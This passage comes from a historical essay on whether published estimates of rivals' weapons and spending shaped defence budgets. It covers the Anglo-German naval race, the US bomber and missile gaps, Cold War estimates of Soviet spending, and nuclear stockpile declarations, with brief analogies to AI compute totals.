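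By July the government was giving other reasons for the extra ships. McKenna pointed to the four large ships that Italy and Austria had each announced, and to the eleven that Germany had laid down in three years against Britain's eight (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*). He also insisted that Germany could only have started one ship early because it wanted the ship sooner. In February 1911, when Britain was already building all eight ships of the 1909 programme, he accepted that Germany had promised the contracts early "only for financial and labour reasons" (Hansard, 1911).

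The overestimate may have changed the timing of British spending more than its total. Germany's full programme would give it 33 dreadnoughts, and Grey said that Britain would eventually have to build a new and larger fleet. With an accurate forecast, Britain might have spread the eight ships over two or three years. That difference in timing would still have mattered to a chancellor trying to pay for old-age pensions.

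### The failed exchange of building data

In the same speech, Grey proposed that the British and German Admiralties exchange figures on their spending and the progress of their ships, perhaps through naval attachés. He thought assurances passed between foreign ministries would never settle suspicions about the actual speed of building. He also worried about disclosure at home, because the debate fed German suspicions of Britain every time a British minister justified a naval increase by describing German ships.

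*How Britain Strove for Peace* (Cook, 1914) reports that Germany refused to let attachés see ships under construction. Talks resumed in 1910, after Britain stopped insisting that any naval agreement must reduce the German programme. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) recounts that Britain's new attaché, Hugh Watson, promoted an exchange of information so eagerly that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for meddling in politics. In March 1911 the German chancellor rejected arms limitation because, he argued, nobody could be certain that a neighbour was not secretly building more than its share, but he was willing to exchange information. A member of Parliament asked what use that would be without limits on building, and Grey replied that removing distrust would itself reduce expenditure (Hansard, 1911).

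That April McKenna announced that the two countries had agreed on an exchange in principle, as the Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911) reported. The exchange never began. Cook says that Britain accepted Germany's conditions on all essential points in January 1912 and received no answer. But in April 1912 Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, told the Commons that negotiations were still in progress, according to Hansard (1912). Cook published his pamphlet in wartime to show that Germany was to blame for the war, so his account of who let the talks lapse should be treated with some caution.

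Grey's prediction therefore went untested. Another reason to doubt it is that Germany and Britain did not respond to each other in the same way. German officials told Grey they would build the same number of ships whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none. If they meant it, exchanging figures could have changed only British spending. It would have reduced that spending only while the German figures were lower than the British feared, and Germany enlarged its programme again in 1912.

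### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new long-range jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at an air display near Moscow. American observers counted 28. By the usual account there were only 18, ten of which flew past, circled out of sight and returned with the other eight. The United States Air Force needed to know the Soviet production rate, and so many aircraft so soon after the prototype suggested mass production. Over the next year, American forecasts of the Soviet heavy bomber force rose to several hundred, with the highest at about 800 bombers by 1960.

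The Soviet Union never came close to the forecasts, and in the early 1960s it had fewer than 200 heavy bombers of all types. The Bison could barely reach the United States and return, and Soviet leaders preferred to spend on missiles. The American forecasters made much the same mistake as the Admiralty by treating factory capacity as a guide to what the government would order.

Congress responded in the summer of 1956 by adding about $900 million to the Air Force budget. President Eisenhower had asked for extra money that spring to build B-52 bombers faster, but he opposed the larger sum as unnecessary. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, had held months of hearings on whether the United States was falling behind. Air Force witnesses gave alarming forecasts that also supported the service's requests for aircraft.

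The photographs that undermined those forecasts came just after Congress had approved the money. The U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Its first missions photographed nine bomber bases in the western Soviet Union and found no Bisons there. Intelligence analysts did not abandon the bomber gap at once, because the aircraft might have been elsewhere. They cut their forecasts over the next two years as more photographs and better evidence about production came in.

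Eisenhower kept the photographs secret even though they would have helped him against his critics. The flights violated Soviet airspace. Soviet radar had tracked them from the beginning, but Moscow protested only in private because a public complaint would have meant admitting that it could not shoot the planes down. Publishing the pictures would have humiliated Khrushchev, shown Soviet commanders what to hide, and probably ended the flights. A government that learned a rival's compute total by espionage would face the same difficulty and might have to let its own legislature go on believing a higher figure.

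Publishing the evidence about Soviet bombers might not have saved much money. The United States built 744 B-52s, the last in 1962, but they also replaced older bombers and could attack the Soviet Union without overseas bases. Neither purpose depended on how many Bisons existed. The secrecy probably mattered more to the missile gap scare that followed. Symington and others still suspected Eisenhower of complacency, and he could not show them the evidence that had proved him right about the bombers.

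### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Khrushchev began to boast about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States in half an hour. He said Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1958, the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that it could have 500 by 1961 or 1962.

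The agencies increasingly disagreed, roughly in line with what each would gain from a large Soviet force. In August 1960 they gave separate figures for the following summer, and these can be compared with the estimates that came later:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in mid- to late 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 |
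| June 1961, most agencies | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961, joint revision | 10 to 25 |

Even the last estimate of the Soviet missile force was too high. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in service and the United States had 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, took hours to prepare and needed an expensive launch site, so Khrushchev deployed a handful and waited for a better design. Meanwhile, he built hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could hit Western Europe. His boasts about Soviet missiles worked for a time because the Americans could not disprove them. U-2 flights had covered only part of the country when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960 and Eisenhower stopped them. By the summer of 1961, satellites had photographed enough of the likely sites to rule out a large hidden force.

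Meanwhile, the United States had sped up several missile programmes. The most important was Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that crews could launch from an underground silo within minutes and factories could produce in large numbers. Eisenhower's last plans provided for about 540 of them. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, became president in January 1961. That spring he expanded Minuteman production capacity and ordered more submarines to carry Polaris missiles.

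The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, continued to plan for around a thousand Minuteman missiles or more after the September revision. He settled on 1,000 in late 1964, and the last of them entered service in 1967. Nearly all of the increase over Eisenhower's plan was therefore made, or at least kept, after the government knew that it was ahead, which suggests that a mistaken belief about Soviet strength was not the main reason for the programme.

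Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims about their missiles, but they could not have done so because the claims were false. They could have honestly declared their four missiles, but the record after September 1961 gives little reason to think this would have kept the American force small. It might have prevented some of the haste of 1958 to 1960 and would have deprived Kennedy of an election issue.

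McNamara himself later gave the best evidence on the other side in a speech in September 1967. He said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about planned Soviet forces. He explained that in 1961 the United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union intended to build a large force but knew that it could, and Minuteman missiles took years to deploy. A count of the missiles in service could not show whether the Soviet Union would build a large force, just as the German declaration of 1909 could not show what would happen in 1913.

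McNamara gave this account six years after the decisions and left out the domestic pressures on him. The Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 missiles, while some White House advisers thought about half that number was enough. McNamara is said to have told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could propose to Congress without a disastrous fight. If so, the size of the force depended partly on domestic bargaining, and better information about Soviet plans would have changed it only by strengthening one side's case.

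The United States also had a strategic reason to build Minuteman that did not depend on a Soviet lead. Bombers on open airfields and early missiles above ground were easy to destroy in a surprise attack, whereas missiles in hardened silos were not. This difference could justify replacing the older weapons even if the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs. It did not determine how many Minuteman missiles to build, which may be why politics had so much influence on the total.

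### Gilpatric's speech and the Soviet response

On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told an audience of business leaders in Virginia that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. He listed some 600 heavy bombers, dozens of ICBMs and six submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by attacking first. Kennedy's advisers had approved the speech, hoping it would reassure allies who still believed in the missile gap and discourage Khrushchev from forcing a confrontation over Berlin, where the Soviet Union was trying to push the Western powers out.

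Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, and much of the American programme was public. Gilpatric's speech showed him that the Americans also knew how few he had and were willing to tell the world. He could no longer use missiles he did not have to win concessions over Berlin or to reassure his allies. The speech therefore differed from the declaration of a secret stockpile, because it changed Khrushchev's view of what others believed about him far more than his view of either arsenal.

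Several Soviet moves that might look like responses to Gilpatric's speech came before it. In July 1961 Khrushchev suspended planned troop cuts and announced an increase of about a third in the published military budget, and in September the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. On 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev announced a test of a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded, and dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement. The speech cannot have caused either decision, although earlier American signals may have influenced both.

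The argument that the disclosure helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis is stronger, but circumstantial. Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in May 1962, seven months after the disclosure. He had few ICBMs, and his engineers needed years to produce a good one in quantity, but he had plenty of medium-range missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet territory. The plan called for 40 launchers in Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit American targets. This was a quick and cheap substitute for the ICBMs he could no longer pretend to have.

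Historians give other reasons for the deployment that would have applied without the speech. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and was running a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government, so Khrushchev had grounds to expect another attack. American Jupiter missiles in Turkey gave him a grievance and a precedent. He may also have wanted a stronger bargaining position over Berlin, and he was competing with China for the leadership of the communist world. In his memoirs, he wrote that his main purpose was to defend Cuba, but added that the missiles would also have evened out the balance of power. He had an interest in presenting a dangerous gamble as the protection of a small ally, and Cuba's defence alone does not easily explain the size of the deployment, because Soviet troops with short-range weapons could have deterred an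 invasion.

Concern about the nuclear balance was therefore probably one of Khrushchev's main motives, but that does not make Gilpatric's speech a main cause. The American lead was real and growing. The first Minuteman missiles were due to enter service in late 1962, and Khrushchev would have known they were coming even if Gilpatric had said nothing. The speech can explain why Khrushchev could no longer rely on a bluff while his engineers caught up. On that reading, it affected the timing and boldness of his response to a problem the American missiles had created.

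The connection between Gilpatric's speech and the later Soviet build-up is weaker still. The Soviet Union went from a few dozen ICBMs in 1962 to about 1,600 launchers in 1972, well above the American total of 1,054. It had begun work on successors to its first missile before Gilpatric spoke in October 1961. Soviet leaders approved the UR-100, the light missile that made up much of the new force, in 1963, after they had been forced to withdraw their missiles from Cuba publicly and while the United States was filling its silos. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and his successors were more generous to the armed forces. By then, Soviet planners would have had ample reason to want more missiles even without the speech.

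## Whether US and Soviet defence budgets followed estimates of each other's spending

The annual US and Soviet defence budgets of the Cold War provide a longer and more ordinary record than the naval scare and the missile gap, which were moments of alarm. For much of that time, the CIA estimated Soviet military spending, the American government published its own budget in detail, and the Soviet government published a total that hardly anyone in the West believed. If credible figures for a rival's spending affect a country's own budget, there should be some sign of it in these budgets.

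### The missing reaction

By the early 1980s, most statistical studies had found no sign that US and Soviet defence budgets followed estimates of each other's spending. *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process*, a doctoral dissertation (Marra, 1984), lists six that found no American reaction to Soviet military spending. Some compared the two countries' totals and others compared changes from year to year. Yet American officials routinely gave Soviet spending as the reason for their budget requests. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1978 that the scale of the Soviet effort, together with uncertainty in international relations, largely explained the size of the American budget.

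Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, tried to resolve the contradiction with a model that follows the budget through several decisions, four of which Marra's dissertation had set out. The armed services make a request, the president recommends a figure, Congress appropriates money, and the Department of Defense spends it. A study of final spending alone can miss a reaction at one of these steps. If the services ask for $10 billion more because of a Soviet increase and Congress cuts $10 billion because of the deficit, total spending will not change.

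Marra assumed that the people at each step watch a few signals in order of importance. He therefore fitted the budget to the first signal, then fitted what remained unexplained to the second, and so on. Marra found that the participants responded to domestic politics, the economy and Soviet behaviour in budgets for the fiscal years 1947 to 1980. The method favours earlier signals because it attributes to them any movement they share with later ones. Marra checked the results against an ordinary regression, which fits all the signals together.

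Ostrom and Marra's 1986 article added public opinion and a new estimate of Soviet spending. They cite, among other sources, successive annual editions of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's tables of world military spending. Old editions are useful because they preserve the figures that circulated when officials drew up each budget, without later corrections that could not have influenced it. Ostrom and Marra concluded that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction was directly responsible for "a very substantial portion" of the American increases after 1978.

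This is probably the closest thing in the historical record to a measured effect of outside estimates on a rival's budget, but it is still a correlation. In 1978 the NATO allies agreed to raise their defence spending by 3 percent a year, in 1979 Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage, and at the end of that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Any of these could have raised the American budget even if the CIA had published nothing.

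Hartley and Russett (1992), in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, used survey data to examine how far American military spending followed what the public wanted. They related changes in spending to changes in opinion, which guards against the false correlations that appear when two series both drift upwards. They also controlled for Soviet military spending, the gap between Soviet and American spending, the federal deficit, and how cooperative or hostile Soviet behaviour was. Opinion had a consistent effect, though it mattered less than Soviet spending or the spending gap, and more than the deficit or Soviet conduct. They found no evidence that the government systematically manipulated opinion to suit its plans.

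That ranking supports Ostrom and Marra, and it may understate the influence of the Soviet figures. Voters who hear that the Soviet Union is outspending their country may ask for a larger budget, and the regression would count that demand as public opinion even though the Soviet figures prompted it.

But models of this kind rest on very few observations. Marra had 34 annual budgets and had to account for wars, recessions and changes of president. Quite different explanations can fit so short a record. Higgs and Kilduff claimed in 1993 that public opinion and one control variable accurately predicted changes in American defence spending from the mid-1960s through the 1980s, without any Soviet figures. Brauer replied in *Public opinion* that from 1986 their model often got even the direction of change wrong. Shishko (1977), in *Defense budget interactions revisited*, used revised CIA figures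 and two statistical techniques to re-estimate an older model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets. Neither technique gave results that could help in choosing American strategy.

### What a Soviet soldier cost in dollars

The CIA could not see the Soviet accounts, so it estimated Soviet defence spending using direct costing, a method described in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024). Analysts listed the equipment, units and people in the Soviet forces and estimated how many of each there were. To get a dollar total, they worked out what each would have cost in the United States. For example, they priced the components and labour for a T-72 tank as if an American factory had built it, and they priced soldiers at American rates of pay.

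The CIA also made estimates in rubles, mainly to judge the burden of defence on the Soviet economy. The choice of currency made a large difference because the Soviet Union paid its conscripts very little. Suppose the American force has 2 million soldiers and 1,000 aircraft, while the Soviet force has 4 million soldiers and 800 aircraft. A soldier costs $20,000 or 2,000 rubles a year, and an aircraft costs 40 million in either currency.

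| | At American prices | At Soviet prices |
|---|---|---|
| American force | $80 billion | 44 billion rubles |
| Soviet force | $112 billion | 40 billion rubles |
| Soviet force compared with American | 40 percent larger | 9 percent smaller |

Comparing the two countries' defence spending in dollars and in rubles gives different answers, and neither is wrong. Each country tends to use more of what is cheap at home, so its forces look larger at the other country's prices. In a 1980 article, *Are the Soviets Really Outspending the U.S. on Defense?*, the economist Franklyn Holzman argued on these grounds that the dollar comparison inflated the gap. *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, an internal CIA paper by Greenslade from before the agency's 1976 revision, had already rejected American pay rates as a measure of the burden on the Soviet economy. Greenslade put that burden at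 about 8 percent of gross national product in rubles and 11 percent in dollars. An anonymous Pentagon official had told a newspaper columnist that it was nearly 20 percent.

*CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (Becker, 1980), a RAND economist's statement to a congressional subcommittee, gives the CIA's side. The CIA had always acknowledged the problem, and its own rough comparison in rubles still put the Soviet Union ahead, though by less. It hesitated to publish more because some American weapons had no Soviet equivalent, and a ruble price for something Soviet factories could not make would be meaningless or infinite. Becker thought a more detailed ruble comparison would probably shrink the Soviet lead further, but there was little demand for one in Washington. The head of Air Force intelligence wrote in 1976 that rubles were "rather meaningless to us, since we don't spend rubles".

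Dollar pricing can also bias the statistical studies. If Congress gives American soldiers a pay rise, the American budget goes up, and so does the estimated cost of every Soviet conscript. Unless a study adjusts for such price changes, the two totals will rise together even if neither government has reacted to the other. Totals in H100-equivalents have a milder form of this problem, since China's total would change if analysts weighted its chips differently.

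### A higher figure for the same army

In the spring of 1976, the CIA announced that it was doubling its estimate of the cost of Soviet defence in rubles. Long (2018), in *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*, gives the revised burden as 11 to 13 percent of Soviet GNP, up from 6 to 8 percent. According to the agency, the Soviet forces cost more than it had thought but were no larger.

The revision therefore comes close to an experiment, because the headline figure doubled while the Soviet army stayed the same. An American planner who cared only about Soviet strength had no reason to change his budget and might even have felt relieved. Representative Les Aspin, a critic of Pentagon spending, argued that the Soviet Union would now find it much harder to expand. Those who already feared Soviet intentions took the same figure as proof that Moscow was sacrificing its economy to win military superiority.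 Becker reports both reactions, along with widespread suspicion that the CIA had given in to Pentagon pressure.

American spending began to rise at about this time, but in January 1976, months before the announcement, President Ford had already recommended what he called a significant increase for the 1977 fiscal year. He may have known about the revision by then, because the CIA had been working on it for at least a year and other agencies were following it closely. The Pentagon was also using Soviet spending to make a different argument. In mid-1976 a journalist reported that one of the Pentagon's most convincing points was a CIA assessment that the Soviet Union was outspending the United States by as much as 60 percent. The CIA made that comparison in dollars, so the change in ruble costs did not affect it.

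Ford's defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, held unclassified briefings on Soviet spending for members of Congress and other influential people, to argue against cuts by the Democratic majority. This suggests that the estimates had at least some influence in Congress, whether or not they had persuaded anyone in the Pentagon. They had little effect on the next administration. Carter took office in January 1977 and promptly cut nearly $3 billion from Ford's defence budget. According to a series that the blog Nintil compiled from published spending shares and historical output data, American military spending fell by about 30 percent between 1968 and 1976, after inflation, and then rose by about 3 percent a year until 1980. The doubling of the estimated Soviet burden was not enough to produce a sharp build-up, which came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the election of Ronald Reagan.

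### A lower figure that changed the argument

In his first plan, in March 1981, Reagan asked for $1.36 trillion for defence over five years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Price Defense?* (1982). His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that the Soviet Union had been raising its military spending by 5 percent a year for a decade. In 1983 Weinberger said, "You've got to build your budget on the Russian budget."

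That February, the Boston Globe reported that CIA analysts no longer believed Weinberger's figure of 5 percent annual growth in Soviet defence spending. They had found that Soviet factories were producing many weapons more slowly than the agency had predicted, and that spending growth since 1979 had been well below 5 percent. Some analysts thought growth might have stopped. If Weinberger had meant what he said about the Soviet budget, the news should have mattered, because growth of 5 percent a year adds 63 percent to a budget in ten years, while growth of 2 percent adds 22 percent.

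A White House file, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Threat* (1983), shows how officials handled evidence of a slowdown in Soviet weapons procurement. In draft testimony, the Defense Department and the CIA acknowledged that procurement had grown little or not at all for four or five years. They added that it had levelled off some 60 percent above the American level, and that Soviet defence as a whole had cost $222 billion in 1981, compared with $154 billion for the United States. An aide on the National Security Council proposed a substitute passage that replaced the slowdown with "some disagreement" among the agencies but kept the 60 percent figure. A draft answer for the president conceded only that the Soviet Union might be "levelling off a bit".

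The officials had switched from citing the growth of Soviet spending to citing its level. This may have been honest, since a country that spends 60 percent more on weapons than its rival each year keeps pulling ahead even if its spending is flat. But officials could then justify the same American programme with either figure, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Soviet budget determined the American one.

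Reagan kept his request for an increase of about 10 percent after inflation in the 1984 fiscal year, and a year later he asked for about 13 percent. Congress approved less than he wanted, but it had been cutting his requests before the new estimate appeared. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted a larger budget, calculated that Congress had removed about $31 billion from the defence budgets for 1981 to 1983. In 1983 Congress approved a target of roughly 5 percent growth for the following year, about half of what Reagan wanted, and the House was considering less. The lower estimate of Soviet spending may have helped the members who wanted these cuts, but the federal deficit, which passed $200 billion that year, was sufficient reason to make them.

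Supporters of the build-up could also use estimates from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which were usually higher than the CIA's. In June 1983 the DIA released an analysis saying that Soviet spending was still growing at its historical 4 percent a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New Evidence of Moscow's Military Threat* (1983). When Senator William Proxmire released testimony by Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, on the stagnation in Soviet procurement, the Pentagon issued a statement in which Gates complained that people were misusing his testimony, according to a press cutting in the CIA archive. In early 1984 the national security adviser told the heads of both agencies to settle their differences. One of his staff complained that the agencies had so far worked only on public relations, and that the DIA was using the right method with incorrect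 figures so that its result would match the CIA's.

The agencies came to agree on the lower figure. They told Congress in a joint report that Soviet military spending had grown by 2 percent a year between 1974 and 1985, half the rate of the preceding decade, and that procurement had grown by about 1 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*). According to Mather's *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low*, a confidential NATO study had reached much the same conclusion in 1984.

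This changes how Ostrom and Marra's finding might be read. Much of the American increase after 1978 came while growth in Soviet defence spending was slowing, though the estimates did not yet show it. If the estimates caused the increase, a truthful and believed Soviet declaration in about 1980 might have saved the United States a good deal of money. But the correction of 1983 did not lower the administration's requests, so it is at least as plausible that the administration used the estimates to argue for a build-up that Reagan wanted anyway. An earlier declaration would have had a somewhat better chance of limiting spending than the correction did, because it would have reached people who had not yet committed themselves.

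### An open budget and a secret one

Soviet planners did not need to estimate American spending because they could read the budget, the hearings and the admirals' complaints. The Soviet government published only one "defence" figure a year, with no breakdown. In 1981 it was 17 billion rubles, or about $26 billion, and it had supposedly stayed near that level for a decade.

Hardly any Western government accepted this declaration. It neither reassured the Pentagon nor settled the argument over American spending, although according to Beaver, advocates of a smaller American budget often cited estimates based on Soviet reporting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which relied heavily on official Soviet statistics in the 1970s, reported Soviet spending of about $63 billion a year at the start of the decade and slightly less in the years that followed, while the CIA's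 estimates rose from around $130 billion to $156 billion. In 1979 SIPRI revised its figures for the decade substantially upwards.

CIA figures show Soviet defence spending rising through most of the 1970s while American spending fell, which suggests that accurate knowledge of a rival's spending was not enough to produce restraint. Brown told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets built when the United States built and also when it cut. Part of the American decline came from the end of the war in Vietnam, which a Soviet planner would rightly have ignored. The Soviet Union was also arming against China. Growth in Soviet spending did slow in the middle of the decade, when American budgets were near their lowest point. This could conceivably have been a delayed response to the American cuts, but economic trouble explains it at least as well.

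The 1980s are a better test, because the American build-up was large, public and clearly aimed at Moscow. Nintil's figures show American military spending rising by more than half between 1980 and 1986. Nintil puts the Soviet response at 12 percent, but that number has little value because the blog assumes that the Soviet Union spent a constant 18 percent of its output on defence from 1978 to 1985. The CIA's more useful estimates show Soviet spending growing by about 2 percent a year until the middle of the decade. The CIA's *Soviet*, an archived news cutting, reports that Gates testified to evidence of some acceleration after 1983. By 1988 growth was about 3 percent, in line with the preceding few years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*.

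An increase from 2 to 3 percent could be a modest response to Reagan, delayed by Soviet five-year planning. It could equally reflect the next generation of weapons entering production, which American officials had predicted in 1983 on the basis of rising Soviet research spending. Errors in the estimates could also easily account for a difference of one percentage point. Unless they are badly wrong, the figures do rule out a Soviet budget that followed the published American one at anything like the same pace. A country can respond to a rival's spending only as far as it can afford to, and the Soviet economy could hardly have supported that pace. By the early 1980s, the CIA was telling Reagan that the Soviet leadership could no longer raise military spending, investment and living standards at the same time.

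On 30 May 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev told the new Congress of People's Deputies that the year's Soviet military budget was 77.3 billion rubles, nearly four times the published figure of 20.2 billion. The new total was still only about 9 percent of Soviet output. The CIA had estimated 15 to 17 percent in 1986, and a SIPRI volume had estimated 10 to 15 percent, according to Papers Past's *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*. American analysts therefore had little reason to change their own estimates. But the declaration showed them that Gorbachev was willing to admit the old figure was false, and it gave Soviet deputies a more realistic total to debate.

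It is hard to find any effect on the American budget, which had been shrinking after inflation since 1986 because of the deficit. Gorbachev had already announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. The Americans could use satellites to watch the divisions leave Eastern Europe, but not to check a budget. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency warned in 1989 that the West had no real way to monitor cuts in Soviet military research. That November, after the Berlin Wall opened, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, told the armed services to look for as much as $180 billion in savings from their plans for the mid-1990s.

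## Official declarations of nuclear stockpiles and what governments spent afterwards

Hardly anyone believed the Soviet Union's published defence budget, so its failure to reassure the Pentagon is weak evidence of how governments respond to declarations they believe. The warhead totals that the United States, Britain and France have published since 2008 are better evidence. Outside specialists largely accepted them, and like compute totals, they show what a country holds at one moment but not what it will build next.

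### Who has declared what

Until 2010 the American government had published the size of its nuclear stockpile only for the years up to 1961. On 3 May 2010 it released the figures for later years, ending with 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. Officials explained the count to reporters that day in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010). The count included active warheads, which were ready for use or nearly so, and inactive ones, which were kept in depots without their tritium (a gas that boosts the explosion and needs regular replacement). It excluded several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and the officials would not break the total down by type.

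Later American releases were irregular. In 2013 the Pentagon refused to give the current figure to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that estimates the world's nuclear arsenals. The Trump administration released a total of 3,822 warheads in March 2018, but in April 2019 it refused, without explanation, to release the next total, according to the Arms Control Association. The Biden administration published a figure of 3,750 in October 2021, then nothing until July 2024, when the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* gave 3,748 for September 2023. In February 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues used their own estimate of about 3,700 in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*.

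Britain followed the first American release within a month. On 26 May 2010 the foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that the stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads, of which up to 160 would be operationally available, according to the UK government's *UK Minister attends Review Conference following UK disclosure of nuclear stockpile* (2010). Britain had published the 160 figure before, but not the overall ceiling. In March 2021 the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* raised the ceiling to 260. Britain still publishes the ceiling, but the review ended publication of the operational and deployed numbers. RUSI's *Going Ballistic* gives the last published limits as 120 operational warheads, with no more than 40 warheads and eight missiles on a submarine at sea.

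France declared in 2008 that it would have fewer than 300 warheads, and its presidents repeated figures of about that size until 2026. In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March that year, Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads and that France would no longer give figures for its arsenal (Macron, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). A summary by the Ministère des Armées confirms the increase, and CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* calls it the first since 1992. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) estimates that France had around 290 warheads before the increase. Nobody outside the French government knows the new target.

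### How much the figures added

A declaration can change a rival's budget only if the rival learns something from it, which was the first of the four tests set out at the start. Specialists learned very little from the American and British totals.

| Declaration | Official figure | Outside estimate already in print | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2010 | 5,113 | 5,200 | 1.7 percent |
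| Britain, 2010 | 225 (ceiling) | 200 | 11 percent |
| United States, 2021 | 3,750 | 3,800 | 1.3 percent |
| United States, 2024 | 3,748 | 3,708 | 1.1 percent |

Kristensen dates the first estimate to February 2009 in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. The Federation has since put the 2010 gap between the estimated and declared stockpiles at 13 warheads, which would fit a newer estimate of 5,100. *Britain Discloses Size of Nuclear Stockpile* (Kristensen, 2010) presumed that Britain's ceiling was also its actual number of warheads. If the stockpile was smaller, the outside estimate was more accurate than it appears.

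These estimates depended partly on government information. Officials had announced in 2004 that they would cut the 2001 stockpile nearly in half, and in 2007 that they would cut a further 15 percent, so an analyst with a good starting figure could track the decline. The estimates became less accurate when the releases stopped. In 2013 the Federation's estimate was 4,650 warheads, but the official series, published later, gives 4,881 for September 2012 and 4,804 for September 2013.

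Outside estimates were much less accurate for warheads that had left the stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* that it had estimated 1,336 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement in 2024, when the government reported about 2,000. It had assumed the government was dismantling them faster than it was. A rival worried about how quickly the United States could expand its arsenal might have cared about that backlog, although a Department of Energy official said in 2010 that returning a retired warhead to service would take a tremendous amount of work.

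Foreign intelligence services presumably knew at least as much as the Federation. The declarations gave them official confirmation and, in the American case, a year-by-year history they could use to check their methods.

### The case for publishing and the fear of helping a rival catch up

The Obama administration released its figure as a conference opened in New York to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. Officials wanted to show that the United States was keeping that promise, since its stockpile had fallen by 84 percent from its 1967 peak. They also hoped to negotiate limits on all warheads, including those in storage, which would be difficult while the totals were secret. CBS News reported that the administration also wanted to press countries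 such as China to disclose more. Hague gave a similar reason, saying that openness would build trust between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

Britain's openness about its stockpile mostly failed to set an example. The director of BASIC, a British disarmament group, predicted in *British last-minute contribution to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference* that it would encourage Russia and China to follow. Neither has published its stockpile, and the negotiations on stored warheads never took place.

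American critics thought the release naive. The Washington Times (2010) argued in an editorial that precise information about American forces would only help adversaries with their strategy. A smaller adversary, in particular, can use a published total to work out how much it must build to catch up.

The argument that disclosing the American stockpile would give rivals a target was weak for China in 2010. Kristensen and a colleague estimated that China had about 240 warheads. That put it 4,873 warheads behind the official American figure and 4,960 behind the earlier outside estimate, a difference too small to matter to any plausible Chinese plan. There is also no sign that China has treated the American stockpile as a target. If it wanted parity, a likelier goal would be the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia, a limit that had been public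 since April 2010.

The timing of China's buildup also doesn't support the argument that publishing stockpile totals prompts rivals to build. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found that China was building some 300 missile silos, most of them apparently begun in 2020 or later. The United States was withholding its total at the time, so publication wasn't necessary for the construction, though secrecy may not have provoked it either. A smaller power might still find catching up more attractive because the leader's arsenal had shrunk, but that is an objection more to cutting the arsenal than to publishing its size.

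The argument would be stronger for a quantity that outsiders estimate badly. Zakaria's range for China's AI compute, for instance, is far wider than the errors in the table.

The British government defended secrecy in 2021 by saying that ambiguity complicates the calculations of potential aggressors. Macron said he wanted to cut short speculation, though withholding the number seems unlikely to do that. A critic writing for BASIC objected that Britain's secrecy would let later governments change policy without publicity. The Federation argued for openness on the grounds that published figures can show that the United States is not secretly building up, and so restrain the worst-case planning that feeds arms races. Of these arguments, the Federation's comes closest to a claim about budgets.

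### What happened to warheads and budgets

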